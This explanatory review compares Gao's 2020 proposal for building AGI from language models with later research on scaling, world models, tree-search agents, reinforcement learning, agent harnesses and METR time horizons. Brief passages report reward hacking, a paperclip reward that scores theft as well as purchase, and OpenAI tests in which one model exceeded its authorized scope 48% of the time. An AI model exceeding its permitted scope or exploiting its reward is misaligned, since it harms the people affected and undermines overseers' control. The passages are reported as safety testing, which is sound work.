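Models with the same loss can differ a great deal in ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov measured this for open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When he held the loss of the underlying pretrained model fixed, scores still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov wasn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models.

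The opposite mismatch also occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two indices of ability, the ECI and the MCI, showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarized an explanation that METR's researchers suggested in December, that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. The loss measures one guess at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. METR offered this only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

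### People are poor predictors of text

Nobody had fairly compared humans with language models when Gwern used human performance as a landmark on the loss curve in 2020. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues traced a popular estimate of human perplexity, 12, to a study that had asked people to rate sentences as human or inhuman and then extrapolated a curve far beyond its data.

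In a direct comparison of people and language models, sixty people played a game in which they read a passage from the web and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, about five hours of play, and did no better than average.

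Some of the gap arose because people aren't used to working with tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, people came considerably closer to the models. Models are also trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to name the most likely one. People can't write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment 54 participants saw the true next token beside one that a small model had proposed, and stated how confident they were in each. The researchers used the ratios between these confidence levels to estimate human perplexity, which was worse than that of GPT-2's smaller versions. This estimate is less reliable than the accuracy figures because the method heavily penalizes poor calibration and some participants found the scoring confusing.

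If people really are this bad at predicting text, models surpassed them at it before GPT-3 existed, while still failing to keep a long story coherent. Shlegeris and colleagues explained why a model can predict text better than people but write less coherently. A person needs to find only one good continuation to write coherently, but a model has to assign the right probability to all the plausible ones to predict well. The model's predictions also improve when it knows thousands of names and habits of style that don't affect whether a text makes sense.

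Gao's slogan that predicting text is equivalent to AI therefore fails for any loss that researchers had measured. GPT-2 lacked general intelligence but predicted text better than people, who have it. This doesn't refute his argument about the limit, but a model that beats people on average loss may still be far from that limit.

### Looking for a world model inside the network

Another way to test Gao's claim is to look inside a trained predictor, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves, with no board or rules. After training, only 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorization, they removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The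 error rate on the excluded games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on an untrained model. They also altered the internal activity so that the probe would read a disc as having the other colour. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, so the model was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves. The text predictor had built a model of what its text described, as Gao had said was possible.

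In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that a model can also predict well with an inaccurate internal map. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the models' next turns were almost always legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets. When they closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, the share of successful routes in one test fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Models trained on random routes coped better than those trained only on efficient ones.

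In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues reported a similar failure in physics, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Their model predicted the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. When they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described those answers were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

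None of these models is a large language model, and an Othello board is a very simple world. Still, the taxi experiment bears directly on Gao's plan to ask a model about actions nobody had tried. Detours were rare in the training routes, so the model's mistakes on them added almost nothing to its loss. The better results from random routes support his 2021 view that more varied data pushes a model towards representing the world itself.

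### Predicting real events

Gao's test was whether larger models would develop an uncanny ability to predict real outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a similar test, ForecastBench, which uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. It scores forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

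In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The best language model scored 0.101. A linear projection from the models' past results had them matching superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. These scores predate the models of 2026, which are much stronger in other fields.

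The leading model was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had improved mainly by making it larger and had not trained to reason at length. One result is weak evidence, but broad knowledge from pretraining appears to help a lot with forecasting, as Gao would have expected. "Uncanny" is still too strong a word, because the model had not yet caught up with the best human forecasters.

### The 2021 forecasts about reasoning

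In 2021, Gao and nostalgebraist made opposite predictions about reasoning. Gao thought reasoning might lag and then improve suddenly, with the loss showing little sign of the improvement. nostalgebraist thought that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it".

Chinchilla's reasoning did lag behind its factual knowledge. Its lower loss brought higher scores than Gopher's in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It scored 92% on US foreign policy and 32% on college mathematics, where guessing gives 25%. A small decline in one subject may be noise, but the 60-point gap between these two subjects is not. Gao's account of the loss implies such a gap, because it has models learning facts before they learn to reason.

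In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems, and reasoning then improved quickly. In late 2026 nostalgebraist observed, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast at that point. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspected the same cause. Since the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, this resembles Gao's prediction of a leap in ability that the loss curve would not show.

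Gao's main forecast was right about the lag and the speed of the change, but he expected the leap to come from next-token prediction itself. It came instead from a second kind of training that rewards correct answers. He had mentioned something like this in 2021, when he wrote that a training objective giving more weight to logical coherence would overturn his reasoning about timing and bring highly intelligent models sooner.

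Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the view that little would come of reasoning. Gwern had suggested in 2022 that automated theorem proving might be near a "phase transition". In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Regardless of who deserves credit for the idea, a system built on language models carried out the proof.

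nostalgebraist was plainly wrong about what would come of reasoning. The narrower doubt, that extra size alone would add little intelligence, is harder to judge from this proof. The system had reinforcement learning, thousands of cooperating agents and a proof checker as well as pretraining. It probably also had a better pretrained model than its predecessors, since gw inferred from OpenAI's chart that the model behind the proof came from the 2026 improvement in pretraining. In 2021 nostalgebraist had also allowed that language models might one day become sub-systems of an AGI, which is how Gao had proposed to use them.

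## Gao's design for an agent, and how agents were built

Gao thought a language model could only be one part of an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. He wrote that GPT-3, "or any potential future GPT-x", has no memory of past interactions and cannot follow goals. In a footnote he compared a pure world model to an oracle AI, a hypothetical system that only answers questions. The second half of *Building AGI Using Language Models* proposes adding the missing parts outside the model.

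### The design

Gao's sample goal was to maximize the number of paperclips, a stock example in writing on AI risk of a trivial goal that a powerful system might pursue disastrously. One could simply ask the model which action would produce the most paperclips. Gao doubted that it could consider everything that might happen well enough to answer sensibly, so he split the question into easier ones:

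1. Describe the agent's situation and have the model continue a list of things the agent could do.
2. Describe a sequence of actions and ask for the result. In Gao's example, the agent goes to eBay, sorts paperclips by price and spends $100 on the first item. How many paperclips will it have?
3. Use Monte Carlo Tree Search, a planning method that tries out many sequences of actions in simulation, to estimate how much reward each possible first action leads to. Take the action with the highest estimate.
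4. Have the model break that action into sub-goals. "Figure out the cheapest way to buy paperclips" might begin with finding the cheapest ones on Amazon.
5. Have the model translate the small steps into code, shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) or keypresses.
6. Turn whatever comes back, such as a screenshot or a web page, into text. Add it to a written summary of the agent's situation, which the model prunes from time to time to make room.

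The cycle then starts again. The model makes all the predictions, but the goal is built into an outside program that queries the model and compares its answers. If prompting wasn't good enough, Gao suggested fine-tuning the model or steering it with a smaller model.

### A small search tree

Suppose the agent has $100 and the model lists two things it could do first. All the numbers in this example are invented.

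| First action | Second action | Predicted paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a shop | Wait for delivery | 6,000 |
| Ask a wholesaler for a quote | Accept the quote | 9,000 |
| Ask a wholesaler for a quote | Haggle | 4,000 |

After one try of each sequence, asking for a quote averages 6,500 paperclips, slightly more than the shop. The search then concentrates on the more promising branches. At each point, a common version of the method tries the action with the highest value of

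Q + w · √(ln N / n)

Q is the action's average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries from that point. The second term favours actions the search has tried less often, and the weight w sets how strongly. With w at 1,000 paperclips, the first ten tries are one of the shop and nine of the wholesaler, eight of which end with an accepted quote. The wholesaler's average is then 8,444. Its score is 8,950 and the shop's is 7,517, so the search tries the wholesaler again. When the search ends, the agent asks the wholesaler for a quote.

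A third possible action is to order the cheapest listing on eBay. It would bring 500 paperclips, but the model wrongly predicts 50,000. The search keeps returning to this branch, and the agent spends its $100 there. Extra tries don't help, because the model makes the same mistake each time.

Search also makes these errors more likely to matter. An action can get a high prediction because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the search selects for both. Suppose 100 actions would each yield 6,000 paperclips, but the model's predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1,000. On average, the highest prediction will be about 8,500, or about 9,850 with 10,000 actions, but the agent will still get 6,000 paperclips. A wider search therefore helps only if the predictions are accurate enough.

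### Tree search with a language model

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built nearly the same search that Gao had described three years earlier. They used the 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA both to propose actions and to predict their results. They attribute the poor planning of language models to the lack of an internal world model. But their method, RAP, gets its world model by giving the same language model a different prompt, which is close to what Gao meant by asking the model.

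Hao and colleagues' main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player moves up to five blocks into required stacks. LLaMA predicted in words how each move would change the blocks. A move earned more reward if the model gave it a high probability and if the predicted arrangement met more of the goal's conditions. For comparison, they also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps without any search.

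| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten attempts correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of the puzzles, a third more than GPT-4, a far stronger model. Nearly all of that lead came from the shorter puzzles. In a later test with the larger Llama-2 70B and puzzles of up to 12 moves, RAP solved 51% in the harder of two settings, compared with 5% for chain of thought. RAP's success rate fell to 9% on the longest puzzles.

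The gain was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. RAP with ten iterations scored 48.6%. Sampling ten ordinary chains of thought and taking the most common answer scored 46.8%, compared with 29.4% for a single chain. Repeated sampling without planning therefore achieved most of the improvement. RAP reached 51.6% when Hao and colleagues combined the answers from its different attempts.

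These results show that Gao's search can work, but in much easier conditions than his. In Blocksworld, fixed rules gave the legal moves, and a program could count how many of the goal's conditions an arrangement met. Someone buying paperclips has no complete list of options and no such count. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) discusses RAP alongside several later methods.

### Training the model to pursue goals

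Developers built the best-known agents differently, using reinforcement learning to change the model itself. They first used it to make models follow instructions. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on good answers written by people, trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can take a goal from the user's instruction, without a separate program to hold the goal. Gao had proposed tuning language models with reinforcement learning in 2019, but his 2020 design does not include it.

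Developers then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both the method that worked and a failed attempt at tree search.

DeepSeek's researchers took the idea of tree search from AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. They divided answers into short steps and used a value model to estimate how promising each partial answer was. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so they limited how far the search could branch, which could leave it stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model guided every step, but it was hard to train well. In the paperclip example, the agent went to eBay because it relied on a value model in the same way. The researchers concluded that tree search could still improve a trained model's answers, but they could not get it to make the model itself steadily better.

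The successful method was simpler. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, with its reasoning followed by an answer, and a program checked the answers. Training made an attempt more or less probable according to

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. If four attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, A is about +1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one.

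The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, but during training the model began to write longer solutions, check its work and go back to try other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this "in-context search". The model explored alternatives, as Gao wanted, but within one long text and with no outside program directing it.

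DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because of reward hacking, in which training exploits the reward model's mistakes instead of improving the answers. It cited a 2022 paper on reward hacking, with Gao as first author. Programs can't check the answers to open-ended requests, so DeepSeek used learned rewards for those. It did so only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps risked reward hacking.

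Pretraining still mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and only larger models made substantial gains. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did later improve, so size was not strictly necessary. These results still support Gao's view that a strong predictor had to come first, though he was wrong about what to add to it.

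### The parts that became ordinary

Much of the rest of Gao's design is now standard. In *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how its coding agent has the model summarize a long history when the context window fills up, then continue from the summary. The article also describes giving sub-tasks to separate agents and using shell commands to examine large files. These methods closely match Gao's text summary, sub-goals and shell commands.

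Agents also operate ordinary software through the screen. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing programs as tasks for the model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Gao expected a separate module to turn each screenshot into text, but current models take images directly.

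The model still relies on an outside program, which developers call a harness, to carry out its commands and return the results. Gao's program would also have done the planning, by comparing simulated futures and picking the best. In an ordinary agent of 2026, the model chooses the next action itself, usually after some written reasoning. Gao's claim that no future GPT could follow goals holds at most for models trained only to predict text, and OpenAI kept the name GPT for models that it trained to do much more.

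### How far agents had come by late 2026

METR measures agents by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

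In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November 2026 METR found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

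Individual time horizon estimates are imprecise. In March 2026 Cotra gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR then had few very long tasks. Tenfold increases in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

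It is unclear how well METR's time horizons carry over to work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed tests of AI ability for one of METR's newer tasks, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

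Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the projections from a general index of ability, not from METR's direct measurements, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But we would expect a gap in this direction if reinforcement learning helps most where success is easy to check.

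People who expected AGI soon still placed it in the future. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected it within two to three years (Free Press Journal, *"It's Soon"*, October 2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. One of those colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, had defended the importance of GPT-3 in 2020.

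### The fire alarm

Gao ended his essay by suggesting that it might be "the closest thing we ever get" to a chance to sound the fire alarm for AGI. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room as students completed a questionnaire. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

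Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for AGI, and that people who waited for one would, "in the best case", act too late to help much. MIRI, the research institute where he works, quoted this line in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

Gao's essay gave readers a reason to think AGI might be nearer than they had supposed, but no assurance that everyone else thought so too. Gao called the design "more a thought experiment" than something about to happen, said that GPT-3 was not good enough at world modelling, and claimed only a "non-negligible chance" that the path would lead to proto-AGI, his word for an early, limited form of AGI. These hedges were reasonable, but readers were unlikely to feel safe acting on such a qualified warning.

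One commenter on the essay suggested using verbal feedback as a reward signal to train reinforcement learning agents. This was closer than Gao's planner to how developers later built agents. DeepSeek, for instance, had a language model compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on 66,000 of its judgements.

Gao wrote very little in the essay about making such an agent safe, although his example is a paperclip maximizer. In a footnote, he wrote that a strong enough agent might not need the ability to act in the real world, but that agents built on language models "probably (hopefully?)" wouldn't get that strong. He did not discuss how to choose a goal or limit the agent's actions. If the reward counts only paperclips, a plan to steal them scores as well as a plan to buy them. Developers now test for a related fault. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether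 they would exceed their authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public release, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.
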